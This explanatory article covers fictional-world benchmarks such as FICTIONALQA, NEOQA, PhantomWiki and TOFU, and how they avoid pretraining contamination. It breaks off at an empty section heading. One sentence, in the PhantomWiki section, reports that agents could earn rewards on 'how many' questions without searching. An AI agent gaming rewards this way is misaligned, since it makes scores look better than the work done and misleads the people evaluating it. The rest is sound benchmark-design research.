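# Fictional-world question sets: testing what language models learn, without contamination from pretraining data

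## What is a fictional-world question set, and what problem does it solve?

A fictional-world question set tests language models on made-up facts. Its makers invent people, places, events or rules, then write documents about them and questions that the documents answer. The invented facts form one consistent account, the fictional world, which should not appear in any text the model has already seen. If the model answers correctly after reading the documents or training on them, it should therefore have got the answer from them.

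One such set, *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025), includes an invented scheme called the Ring of Silence Protocol. The original documents are written as news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and similar texts, but this example uses a single sentence: "Engineers held the first pilot test of the Ring of Silence Protocol at Lake Ypsilon." The question is where the first pilot test took place. A tester can ask a model this question in three ways, which differ in where a correct answer can come from.

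A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which its developers have it predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Parametric knowledge is what the model can later recall from those weights, with no document in the prompt.

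In a blind test, the model gets only the question. It hasn't been trained on the documents, so it should fail. If it names Lake Ypsilon anyway, either it guessed or the fact was less novel than its inventors believed. In an in-context test, the document is included with the question in the prompt, the text given to the model. The model's weights don't change, so a model that succeeds is doing in-context learning, which means using information supplied in the prompt. In a fine-tuning test, researchers train the model further on the documents, then ask the questions without them, so the answer has to come from the changed weights. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also pose each question with its source document in the prompt to check whether it can be answered at all. They call this the informed condition.

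### Why real facts make poor test material

If a model has just been given an article about a real footballer and correctly names his club, the answer could come from the article or from pretraining data. This ambiguity is due to contamination, which means that the test questions, their answers or the facts behind them were in the training data before the test. *ORDER* (2026), a test set for AI systems that act in physical surroundings, notes that if the teaching text overlaps with pretraining data, a better score may reflect new knowledge or the retrieval of old knowledge.

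A quiz about this week's news asks about things no finished model has read, but later models may train on that news. *RealTime QA* (2022) collected multiple-choice questions every week from CNN, The Week and USA Today. In *NEOQA* (2025), Glockner, Jiang and colleagues took the questions from June 2022 to January 2024, extended the collection through September 2024, and tested GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, on it without providing any articles. The model answered older questions more accurately than newer ones. Its accuracy dropped sharply around March 2023, months before its reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, the date at which its training data supposedly end. Even on news it could not have seen, it scored above the 25% expected from picking randomly among four options. Glockner and colleagues think this is probably because common sense rules out some of the wrong options.

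A falling curve of this kind may only mean that the quiz writers of 2024 set harder questions. A more recent experiment, *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), addresses most of that worry. It asks models 200 financial questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026, without giving them any documents. Nine of the ten models in the main comparison did significantly worse towards the later months. Four older models, whose training ended too early to help them, answered the same questions and mostly scored around the chance rate of 25%. All five recent models compared with this control group showed a clearly larger drop than the older models did. The drop can be very large. When asked for a company's earnings per share in a given quarter, GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the true figure 87% of the time if the result had appeared before its knowledge began to decline, and 31% of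 the time if the result appeared after its knowledge had reached its lowest level.

MuSiQue, a question set released in 2021, has the same problem, although its makers intended models to be unable to answer without the reference text. Its questions are multi-hop, meaning that the answer requires joining facts from several documents (for example, who gave his name to the city where a certain actor was born?). *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) notes that Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model from 2024, scores over 26% F1 with no documents. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. For example, if the reference is "Lake Ypsilon", the answer "Northern Lake Ypsilon" has P = 2/3 and R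 = 1, so it scores 0.8.

The figure comes from *From RAG to Memory* (2025), a paper about retrieval systems, which find relevant documents and put them in the prompt. The exact score is 26.1 without documents and 48.6 with the best retrieval system. Someone who saw only the second score might credit all of it to finding and reading the right passages, but the model can get more than half as much without reading anything. The problem is worse with stronger models. In *Hi-Q* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scores 21.7 F1 on MuSiQue without documents and GPT-5 scores 37.6, and GPT-5 often filled in intermediate links of the reasoning chain that no search had retrieved. This can happen even if a developer never trained on MuSiQue's questions, because the facts needed to answer them are in Wikipedia.

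### The other remedies

The most direct remedy is to ask only about what changed after the model's cutoff. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a program that reads Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, many with start and end dates. For each subject and relation, the program sorts the objects by date and looks for a change after the cutoff. For example, Lionel Messi's team was Paris Saint-Germain until 30 June 2023 and Inter Miami from 15 July. The program then finds a version of the Wikipedia article from after the change, checks that the summary mentions both Messi and the new club, and fills in a question template. Human checkers judged about 97% of the answers correct.

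Most models did worse on facts from after their cutoffs, even with the relevant article in the prompt. Over the months tested, Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, chose the correct option less often (down from 91.0% to 85.5% of questions) and the outdated answer more often (up from 6.4% to 13.3%). So memory affects scores even on reading tests, where it raises them while the old fact is still true and lowers them afterwards.

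The program takes little effort to run, an advantage over question sets that people must maintain. RealTime QA depends on outside quiz pages for about thirty questions a week, according to *OKBench* (2025), and Wu and colleagues found that it had hardly been kept current. The weakness of relying on a cutoff date is that newer models have later cutoffs, so the questions expire with each new generation of models, and scores from different years are based on different questions.

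*LLMLagBench* (2025) also finds that models frequently have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training, rather than a single cutoff date. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 as the cutoff of GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Li and colleagues estimate that its financial knowledge didn't reach its low point until June. Wu and colleagues describe their benchmark as strictly contamination-free, which seems too strong because that depends on the published cutoff date being accurate.

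Models can also infer recent facts. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), they correctly answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of fresh news questions offline. When asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, many leading models inferred from the CIA's history that it was responsible. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) used facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, and a model called Luna got 24 of 103 open questions right without searching. Luna may have inferred some of those answers. Given what Li and colleagues found for Sol, whose official cutoff is that same day, Luna may equally have learned some from data after the official date, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

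Another option is to keep the test private. Outsiders then cannot check it for bad questions, and the owner has to trust everyone who handles it, including the developer whose servers receive the questions. The test is no longer reliable after the first leak, which the owner may never notice. Even if the test never leaks, secrecy hides only the questions and not the facts behind them, so a model may still answer a secret question about a well-known city from what it learned in pretraining.

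Rewording old items takes the least work, as a language model can do it in bulk, but Wu and colleagues warn that this may introduce mistakes and biases. Its benefit is also doubtful. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose data are public, for items that match a test question in substance but differ in wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. When they trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a reasoning test, its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. If training on a paraphrase helps with the original, there is little reason to expect a reworded test to be unaffected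 by training on the original, even when the test is first released.

If a model's accuracy does not drop on material from after its training cutoff, that is only weak evidence that the test is free of contamination. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a model write 1,643 multi-step problems from mathematics and physics papers. Accuracy did not drop on problems from papers published after the cutoff, and on average it rose by 2.2 points. It mostly did drop on fill-in-the-blank questions taken from abstracts in the same collection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that rewriting the material keeps models from recognising the source. But the difference could also arise because the fill-in-the-blank questions require recalling a phrase, while the problems require a long derivation.

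### Making the facts up

Changing the names in a question goes further than rewording it, and is a step towards inventing the content. *From RAG to Memory* includes questions from a benchmark called LV-Eval, whose makers replaced keywords and phrases to keep models from answering from memory. Without documents, Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.0 F1 on these questions, against 47.3 on HotpotQA, an older multi-hop set. But even the best retrieval system scored only 12.9 on the LV-Eval questions, so their difficulty explains part of the low score.

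Gu and colleagues removed the ambiguity by using parallel worlds, two versions of one corpus that have the same structure but use real names in one and invented names in the other. Without documents, models scored about 20 F1 on the questions with real names and close to zero on the same questions with invented names. With the right documents in the prompt, they did at least as well on the invented version as on the real one. So the scores without documents fell because the models could no longer rely on memory, not because the questions were harder.

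Researchers were testing machines on invented worlds before they worried about contamination. In 2015, Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook published the bAbI tasks, short stories from a simulated world in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up, followed by questions such as where the football is. Researchers trained models directly on these stories to isolate one reasoning skill at a time. Later, researchers used invented facts to study how models store information. In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models from scratch on synthetic biographies to see when the ability to answer questions about the people in them appears. TOFU, from 2024, consists of questions and answers about fictitious authors, which researchers use to test whether they can make a model forget what it has learned. New News, a small collection of 75 hypothetical news articles and 375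 questions, appeared in 2025, as did the much larger sets by Glockner, Kirchenbauer, Gu and their colleagues. *ORDER* also invents physics, with a "Rubescent Decay Field" that governs red objects.

For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts spent about 20 hours on each context (a body of new material together with its tasks). A model that could not see the context solved under 1% of the tasks, so the tasks did depend on the new material. Fiction can't account for all of that, because *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) classes only 184 of the 500 contexts as fictional and most of the others as public documents. Having a language model write the world is far cheaper than having experts do it, but introduces errors of its own. A fictional set also stops being a clean test once its documents enter training data, but when that happens does not depend on any model's cutoff,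 and anyone who has the program that wrote the world can use it to write another.

What such a set offers is an inference from a correct answer to learning. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. The invented facts, and anything from which one could derive them, are absent from all the data on which the model trained before the test.
2. A model without the documents cannot guess the answers from the wording of the questions, the options on offer or general knowledge.
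3. Each question has one correct answer, the documents supply it, and the scoring recognises it.
4. If scores rise once the model has had the documents, they rise because of the particular facts in them.
5. Therefore a correct answer shows that the model learned the fact from the documents.

Of these premises, absence from the training data is the easiest to secure when the questions are written and the hardest to maintain after publication. No real set is completely free from guessing, so researchers run blind tests and compare scores with the blind score instead of with zero. The premise about particular facts is the most likely to fail in fine-tuning tests. A model trained on a few thousand invented news stories also learns their general style and typical content, and this distributional learning can raise its scores even if it learns no single fact. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect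 that distributional learning accounts for much of the improvement they measured.

The inference also works only when a model succeeds. Gu and colleagues observe that when a model fails on an invented world, the reasoning may have been too hard for it, or it may have lacked the background knowledge it usually relies on. None of the five steps concerns real facts, but most people who use these sets want to know how models learn about the actual world. They must therefore also assume that a model learns about Lake Ypsilon in much the same way as it would learn about a real lake.

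## How is a fictional world built?

The makers of a fictional world can pay people to write its documents and questions, have a language model write them in stages, or write a program that generates them. The choice affects how natural the documents sound, how reliable the answers are, and how much work it takes to build a replacement once models have trained on the first version.

### People write the documents

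Paid human writers created the fictional world in *REPLIQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024). ServiceNow, a software company, hired a data-annotation firm, which assigned 80 to 90 writers and 40 to 50 annotators in India. Over about three months, they produced 17,954 documents of roughly 1,000 words each, with five questions per document, or 89,770 in total.

Each writer received one of 17 topics, such as company policies, regional folklore or local sports, and made up an article about it. One article, on cybersecurity news, reports a ransomware attack on Greenfield University in October 2023. The writers could research the topic but had to invent the people, places and organisations. They used random name generators, altered common names or thought up new ones. According to the firm, its staff then searched online to make sure no name belonged to anyone real.

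A second group wrote the questions without seeing the full documents. A program shortened each document (to between 57% and 69% of its length in the ten examples the firm supplied), and an annotator wrote five questions from the short version. Another annotator then read the whole document, answered the questions from it alone and copied out the paragraph that contained each answer. Because the question writers didn't know exactly what the full text covered, about 20% of their questions have no answer in it. Monteiro and colleagues wanted unanswerable questions so they could test deflection, which means declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient. The firm paid annotators the same fee whether they answered a question or marked it unanswerable, so they had no financial reason to force an answer, although marking it unanswerable may have been the quicker way to earn the fee.

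The firm paid 400 rupees for writing a document, 75 for its questions, 75 for its answers and 70 for checking the result. These payments total about 11 million rupees for the whole set, or roughly 130,000 US dollars at the time, excluding the firm's margin.

It is less certain that people wrote every word. Monteiro and colleagues found about 130 documents with unfilled placeholders such as "[Your Company]". Another 25 end with a note such as "[Conclusion omitted as per user request]", though the firm's instructions to its writers contain no such request. The firm says that its writers used no language model, and a program that detects machine-written text gave no clear result. Still, a chatbot writes such a note when told to skip the conclusion, and it is hard to think of another reason for a paid author to type one. These notes remain only where nobody deleted them, so we can't use them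 to estimate how many other documents came from a model.

Human writing has generally become hard to buy. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected a small sample of crowdworkers' answers to compare with models' output, but left it out of the comparison because they suspected that models had written most of it.

The firm does not instruct writers to make their documents consistent with one another, so the result is closer to 18,000 tiny worlds than to a single large one. This is not a problem when each question concerns one document, but it rules out questions that require combining facts from several.

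### A language model writes them in stages

For *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, do all the writing. Their pipeline has four stages, each of which feeds the next:

1. The model writes 100 seed events, each a one-paragraph premise. Every prompt gives a year and a few random words for inspiration. It also rules out science-fiction topics such as time travel and asks for events on Earth, for example ones that could have happened but never did.
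2. The model expands each seed event into a fact sheet, which lists the people and organisations involved, the course of events, the places, the dates and the reasons why things happened. Most of these details are new, since the premise is so short.
3. From each fact sheet the model writes 15 documents in five styles: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. This makes 1,500 documents.
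4. For each document the model writes five questions with their answers, and states each underlying fact as a plain sentence. This makes 7,500 questions.

The question about the Ring of Silence Protocol comes from a corporate manual about the first of the 100 events. All 15 documents about an event are based on the same fact sheet, so they should agree on where the pilot test took place but describe it in different words. Researchers can withhold one style or one whole event from training and see what difference it makes.

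The same model then tried to answer every question twice, once without the document and once with it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues dropped the questions it answered correctly without the document, and word-for-word repeats, and used the remaining 3,036 in their experiments.

They also varied the temperature from stage to stage. To write text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program picks one at random according to these probabilities. At temperature T, the program first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. If one token is twice as likely as another at T = 1, it is about 2.7 times as likely at T = 0.7 and 1,024 times as likely at T = 0.1, so at T = 0.1 the program almost always picks the most likely token.

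Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for the seed events and documents, 0.7 for the fact sheets, and 0.1 for the questions and answers. They explain only that this controls diversity, but their reasons are fairly easy to infer. The seed events and documents need the most variety. A fact sheet also needs new details, but these must fit the premise and one another. When writing questions and answers, the model should report what the document states, and an unlikely word in an answer is probably a mistake.

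### A program generates the facts and the text

Both of these methods require someone to check the answers. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of that work by using a program that creates the facts first, then derives the documents, questions and answers from them.

A program starts from a random seed, a number that determines all its random choices. It builds family trees one person at a time and makes any two people friends with a fixed probability. It gives each person a name, a date of birth that fits the family tree, one of more than 300 jobs and one of more than 600 hobbies. It then fills in templates to produce a short article about each person, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching."

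A small grammar, a set of rules for building sentences, generates the questions. The first rule starts a question with "Who is R?". The second replaces R with "the friend of R′", or the same phrase with another relation, and the third replaces R′ with either a name or another R. Applying each rule once can give "Who is the friend of David?". Repeating the last two gives questions of any length, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?".

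To work out the answers, the program stores the world in Prolog, a programming language for logical deduction. The world consists of facts, such as David's hobby, and rules, such as "Y is a nephew of X if X has a sibling A and A has a son Y." If a question asks for the nephews of a birdwatcher's friends, Prolog finds every birdwatcher, then all their friends, then all those friends' nephews, and returns the list. The answer is correct by construction, so nobody has to check it against the articles.

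The makers can also control difficulty exactly. The articles mention only close relations such as siblings and sons, so finding a nephew takes two reasoning steps and finding a second cousin takes five. They can vary the number of articles separately, to test how well a system finds the relevant ones. A world of 1,000 people takes under three seconds to generate, and a world of a million takes just under four hours.

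The number of possible worlds is enormous. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, and each pair may or may not be friends, so there are 2¹²²⁵ possible friendship networks, a number with 369 digits. But all these worlds contain the same kinds of fact, worded in the same way.

The templates also produce dull and slightly odd prose ("The job of David is a farmer"). Gong and colleagues tried having Llama-3.3-70B write the articles instead, but found factual errors in them and went back to templates.

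Other researchers can reuse such a program. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains AI agents to search for answers in a PhantomWiki world of 1,000 people, then tests them in two new worlds, one of the same size and one ten times larger. Making the new worlds took little more than changing the random seed. The project also extended the grammar to cover comparisons and dropped "how many" questions because agents could too easily earn rewards on them without searching.

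A program can also present the same facts in different ways. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) does this with VeyraBench, a test built on an invented universe called the Book of Veyra. The universe has 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, and the program assembles their names from syllables. Every entry of a given type has the same set of attributes. A solar system, for example, has a star, a discoverer, a founding year and a diameter.

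The program writes out this universe in four formats: headed sections with bullet points, plain lines, flowing prose and tables. The facts, the units and the wording of the values are the same in all four, which human authors would struggle to guarantee in a long text. Any difference in a model's accuracy between versions must therefore come from the format. In one test of about 2,200 entries, Claude Haiku answered 38% of the recall questions correctly from the plain-line version and 82% to 87% from the other three.

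The table version uses 37% more tokens than the plain one to present the same facts.

Eliav also had to decide how similar to make the entries. Many solar systems share a discoverer, and many guilds have similar founding years, which makes them easier for a model to mix up. But for the scored questions, Eliav used only facts that are hard to guess, such as a person's name drawn from a list of about a thousand.

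The published random seed is 42, and anyone who runs the program with it gets exactly the same files. This helps others repeat the experiment, but a tester who wants a world that no model has seen needs a different seed.

### How the methods compare

A fourth way is to replace the names throughout a real corpus, as Gu and colleagues did for their parallel worlds. This preserves natural prose and realistic connections between facts. Changing the facts consistently is harder. Gong and colleagues point out that if Mozart's year of birth becomes 2025, the article about Beethoven can no longer include the possibility that the two met in 1787.

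| | People write | A language model writes | A program generates | Renaming a real corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High: 620 rupees and at least an hour's work per document | Low: a few thousand requests to a model | Almost nothing once the program exists | Moderate: every mention of a name must change |
| Consistency | Good within a document, none across documents | Fairly good within an event, but needs checking | Guaranteed | Same as the original, if no name slips through |
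| Naturalness | High | High | Low | High |
| Variety | Wide: 17 topics and at least 80 writers | Low unless the makers take steps to raise it | Endless combinations of a few kinds of fact | Same as the original |
| Control over reasoning steps | Little | Little | Exact | Limited to links in the original |
| Ease of making a fresh copy | Hard: hire everyone again | Fairly easy: run the prompts again and recheck | Very easy: change the random seed | Easy to rename again, but the facts underneath stay the same |

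The best way to build a fictional world depends on the test. A tester who wants to find out how many steps of reasoning a model can manage needs to know the number of steps in each question, and only a program supplies that reliably. Template-generated text is a poor substitute for real text in studies of how models learn from ordinary training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted documents that could pass for web pages, and they criticised earlier sets for their formulaic sentences.

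They gave up some control in return. Their prompts ask for simple facts that usually appear in one passage of the document. This makes the answers easier to score, but the questions rarely require more than finding that passage.

### Why model-written worlds lack variety

Despite the random words and the careful prompts, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found many duplicate questions. They removed only those with identical wording, so near-duplicates remain. An encyclopedia entry about the first event led to the question of where a certain sound-absorbing moat was first used, and the answer is again Lake Ypsilon.

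Names may recur too. In one multiple-choice question about the entrepreneur behind some AI-driven ice cream carts, the correct answer is Lila Sorvino, and the distractors include Dr. Lila Harrington and Lillian Abbott. The distractors come from answers to other questions in the set.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also suspect that documents about different events overlap more than they intended, because training a model on some of the events also raised its scores on questions about held-out events, whose documents it had never seen. To look for an explanation, they measured shared names and words using Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two collections share divided by the number that occur in either. The similarity never exceeded 0.07 for names in the documents. It reached 0.39 for words, but was no higher for the questions on which the model had improved than for the rest. The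 documents could still overlap in other ways, since two stories can have the same plot without sharing any names.

Low variety also reduces the number of independent tests in a set. The 3,036 questions concern only 100 events, and if some of those events resemble one another, the set has fewer than 100 independent tests.

The underlying cause is that a language model gives some answers much more often than others, even when asked to choose at random. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked three small open models of the time for an English first name "chosen completely at random". Gemma chose Anya about 40% of the time. Each model produced between 129 and 225 different names in 1,000 attempts, while a random sample of 1,000 American babies born in 2022 had 714. When asked for a number from one to ten, Gemma and Llama-2 both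 chose five more than 60% of the time. A model that gets 100 separate requests for an invented event has no record of its previous answers, so it can't avoid repeating them.

Later models still do this, though researchers disagree about how badly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. To compare answers, they converted each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculated the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

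Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other. In the responses Jiang and colleagues collected, they found that even pairs of answers expressing different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. They also point out that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether people would give more varied answers.

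In their own experiment, however, they asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The rest used 36 other comparisons, most of them rare.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) finds the same lack of variety in 13 languages and describes the causes as unclear. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different companies are similar because they share training data or were trained on text that other models wrote.

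### Ways to increase variety

Raising the temperature makes a model's output more varied, but it soon stops working. Zhang and colleagues would have needed a temperature above 10 to match the variety they got from their models by other means, and text tends to become incoherent well below that.

The random words and years in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' prompts make every request different, so the model's most likely answer should change from one request to the next. They also suggest increasing variety by using stronger models or several models together. Using several models looks less promising in light of later work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who tested 15 models from three companies and found that they still mostly gave the same answer about the river.

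Rewording the prompt helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives, one of which told the model to think of the metaphor that most models would write and then choose a different one. The best prompt more than tripled the variety of the pooled answers by one measure based on embeddings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0 with the two strongest prompts, a change that was not statistically significant. This number is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of answers that express idea i, so four equally common ideas give 4. Anyone who checks a fictional world with embeddings alone could mistake more varied wording for more varied events.

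In their data, some models answered with a list of several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such lists. The researchers didn't follow this up, but it suggests that asking for 20 possible events at once and picking one at random might produce less common events than asking for a single event 20 times.

A more thorough approach is to retrain the model that writes the world. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models to match a target distribution p\*, such as the real frequencies of babies' names. Training minimises −Σ p\*(y) log p(y), which is smallest when p(y), the model's probability of giving answer y, equals p\*(y) for every answer. After training on a sample of 200 names, the models produced between 442 and 490 different names in 1,000 attempts, and most of their answers were names outside the sample. The effect carried over to other tasks. A model trained this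 way wrote synthetic biographies with four times as many different first names and three times as many birthplaces, but only 1.5 times as many careers. The method requires access to the model's weights, which the developers of the strongest models rarely give.

Leaving the random choices to a program may be simpler. *REPLIQA* did this for names, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues did it for the words in their prompts. A program could also choose all the facts, so that the language model only has to turn them into readable prose. Gong and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.3-70B and gave up because of its errors. A current model would probably make fewer, but someone would still have to check each article against its list of facts.

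## How different from reality must the world be, and how is its novelty checked?

If a writer renames the Titanic the Oravelle but keeps the first voyage, the iceberg, the sinking and the shortage of lifeboats, a model that was not trained on the story can probably still answer correctly when asked what the ship struck, because its pretraining data covered the Titanic.

A fictional world's names, facts and patterns can each be new. Names are new if no real person or thing has them. Facts are new if nobody could work them out from real events. Patterns are new if events unfold, or rules operate, in ways that existing text does not make familiar. The story of the Oravelle is an old one with a new name. Even a story with new facts can follow an old pattern. For example, a food company with an invented founder, products and dates may still go from accusation to apology to inquiry, as companies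 in trouble often do. A model could guess that there was an inquiry, but not who led it.

A fictional world's patterns can be new even when its names are ordinary. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of fictional languages to several models without showing any example of the output. They chose rules whose correct output is unlikely in ordinary text, so that familiar word patterns often lead to the wrong answer. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. A model can't get such a translation right just by continuing familiar patterns. This kind of novelty is harder to check than that of a name, because someone has to judge which outputs are unlikely in ordinary text.

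How much novelty a test needs depends on its questions. New names and facts are enough if the answer is an invented surname. But if the question is why a fictional company closed, a model may be able to guess the answer from a familiar pattern.

### Random turns in the story

GPT-4o wrote the fictional news stories in NEOQA. Invented names alone would not have made the stories new, because the model might have retold real events from its training data. Glockner and colleagues therefore chose at random what happens next in each story.

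Each story is a timeline of ten events. After each event, GPT-4o drafts a varied set of summaries of what could happen next, and a program picks one at random. GPT-4o then turns that summary into three mutually exclusive ones, and the program randomly picks one of them to be the next event.

If GPT-4o is drawing on a particular real case, at most one of the three summaries can match the real events. The story therefore has at least a two-in-three chance of departing from that case at each turn. A timeline has nine turns, so the chance of following the case to the end is at most (1/3)⁹, or 1 in 19,683.

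The first event has no such protection. It comes from one of 15 general premises that Glockner and colleagues drew at random from a stock of 4,000 (20 news genres, 20 types of event in each, and ten summaries of each type). In one premise in the stock, a coastal city prepares for its first seafood festival, which must have happened many times. A story can also become less like one real case and more like another.

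Random turns do less to remove familiar patterns. In one timeline, a company called Amber Glaze Delights is accused of unethical sourcing. In one of the summaries for the second event, the company suspends operations for an internal audit, but the program did not pick that summary. Yet a few months later in the story, a food blogger called Selvia Renek writes about the company's audit findings. GPT-4o probably included an audit anyway because audits are so common in news of this kind.

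This matters less for NEOQA because many of its questions are about details that the pattern doesn't determine. For example, one question is how many days passed between the announcement of a public forum and the forum itself, which a model can't work out from knowing how food scandals usually go.

### How far from reality?

Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who wanted documents that could pass for web pages, stay close to the real world and rule out science fiction.

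Glockner and colleagues also keep physical law and common sense in NEOQA, so the documents don't have to explain everything and a model can use ordinary reasoning to combine what it reads. But they move further from reality in geography and institutions. For example, an invented person named Selvia Renek has the nationality "Varentian" and studied at the University of Alveris. They can give an invented country any history they like, whereas a scandal set in France would have to fit with everything a model has learned about France.

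*ORDER* goes much further and invents a new physics for familiar objects. Each object has one of nine colours, five shapes, three sizes and three textures, which makes 405 kinds of object. Existing vision models can recognise them, but the rules for what a colour does, or how two objects affect each other, are made up. In the main task, a model gets a description of two to five objects and must put them in the order a robot can safely handle them.

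The score is C/(C + D), where C is the number of pairs of objects the model orders correctly and D is the number it orders incorrectly. Four objects form six pairs, so a model that gets five of them right scores 0.83. Random ordering scores 0.5 on average. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.441 over 253 scenes without being given the rules. Roughly calculated, the score from random ordering over that many scenes would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's result.

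*ORDER* attributes GPT-4.1's score of below 0.5 to a conflict between the invented physics and what the model learned in pretraining. That is plausible, but the score would fall below 0.5 even without such a conflict if the model tended to move the most harmless-looking object first and the invented rules usually put that object last.

All three approaches use invented facts. Some of these facts only add to reality, such as an engineering test at Lake Ypsilon, which doesn't conflict with anything a model has learned about other lakes. Others contradict reality, such as red objects giving off a field that real red objects lack.

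Whether a fictional fact contradicts reality or only adds to it affects what a result can show. If the fact contradicts reality, a correct answer is stronger evidence of learning, because the model's existing knowledge would have led it to a different answer. But a wrong answer is weaker evidence of a failure to learn, because the model may have learned the new fact and still answered from the old one. When a fact only adds to reality, common sense is more likely to help the model guess the answer, but its existing knowledge rarely interferes.

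For most practical purposes, testing whether a model can learn additions to what it knows seems more relevant than testing whether it can learn contradictions. *ORDER* is meant to stand in for robots that must learn unpublished rules, for example in a pharmacy or a plant that handles nuclear material. A pharmacy's rules about the order in which to dispense drugs mostly add to general chemistry rather than contradict it. A model that does badly on *ORDER* because its old knowledge interferes might therefore still learn the pharmacy's rules without much trouble.

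### Collisions in TOFU

The makers of a fictional world can contradict reality unintentionally. For *TOFU*, a benchmark on forgetting, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. They say that the data are entirely fabricated and that a model's pretraining data therefore can't contain any trace of them.

Maini and colleagues first tried a simple prompt, which produced 50 very similar authors. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, and most of their titles contained words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". So Maini and colleagues specified details such as each author's birthplace, genre and parents' occupations. For the titles, they used a list of real books from Goodreads. According to the paper, they picked keywords from two books in each genre, but according to the project's website, they picked the books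 rather than keywords. They prompted GPT-4 to make up random titles based on the "provided book names".

GPT-4 therefore started from real titles, or words from them, but was not told to reuse them. Some of its titles still match those of real books. Evelyn Desmet, an invented dystopian novelist from Brussels, is credited with *The Last Refuge*, which is also the title of a 2005 crime novel by Chris Knopf and a 2012 thriller by Ben Coes. This could be a coincidence, since short, dramatic phrases are popular as titles. The longer prompt also did not stop GPT-4 from repeating certain words. Each of the first five authors in the published set has at least one title that includes "echo", "shadow" or "whisper".

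The shared title is a small problem if the question is what Desmet wrote, because a model learns nothing about Desmet from reading about Coes. It is a bigger problem if the question gives the title and asks for the author, since the model may then have two other candidates.

The prizes are a bigger problem because they are real and their winners are public. Desmet has won the Nebula Award for Best Novel, and another invented author, Anara Yusifova, has won the Man Booker International Prize for *The Mechanic's Daughter*. These facts contradict the lists of winners that many models have learned. Invented prizes would have avoided the conflict.

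### Looking names up

The simplest way to check that a name is new is to search for it. In NEOQA, a program searches Wikipedia for every new name and recognises variants, such as "Obama" for "Barack Obama". If it finds a match, GPT-4o proposes other names until the search returns nothing. The program also checks the details in each character's file, such as where the character studied.

Glockner and colleagues describe this as a way to avoid well-known entities, and it can't do much more. Most people, shops and villages have no Wikipedia article, but many appear somewhere on the web and so perhaps in a model's training data.

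A register of medicines would catch more existing drug names, and a gazetteer more existing town names, but a name that is unused in one field can be taken in another. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses statements about made-up cities, drugs and words. To make these names, a program counts how often each letter follows a given short run of letters in a list of real names, then builds new names letter by letter with the same frequencies. The results include the city of Norminsk, in a place called Jamoates, and a drug called Alumil.

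The makers validated the names to reduce the chance of a match with a real entity, but a name that looks like nonsense can still be in use. The invented drug Alumil shares its name with a Greek manufacturer of aluminium systems, which a search of medicines would not reveal, and Jamoates is one letter away from "jamoats", the municipalities of Tajikistan. Neither match would help a model work out what the drug treats or where Norminsk lies.

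### Counting names in the training data

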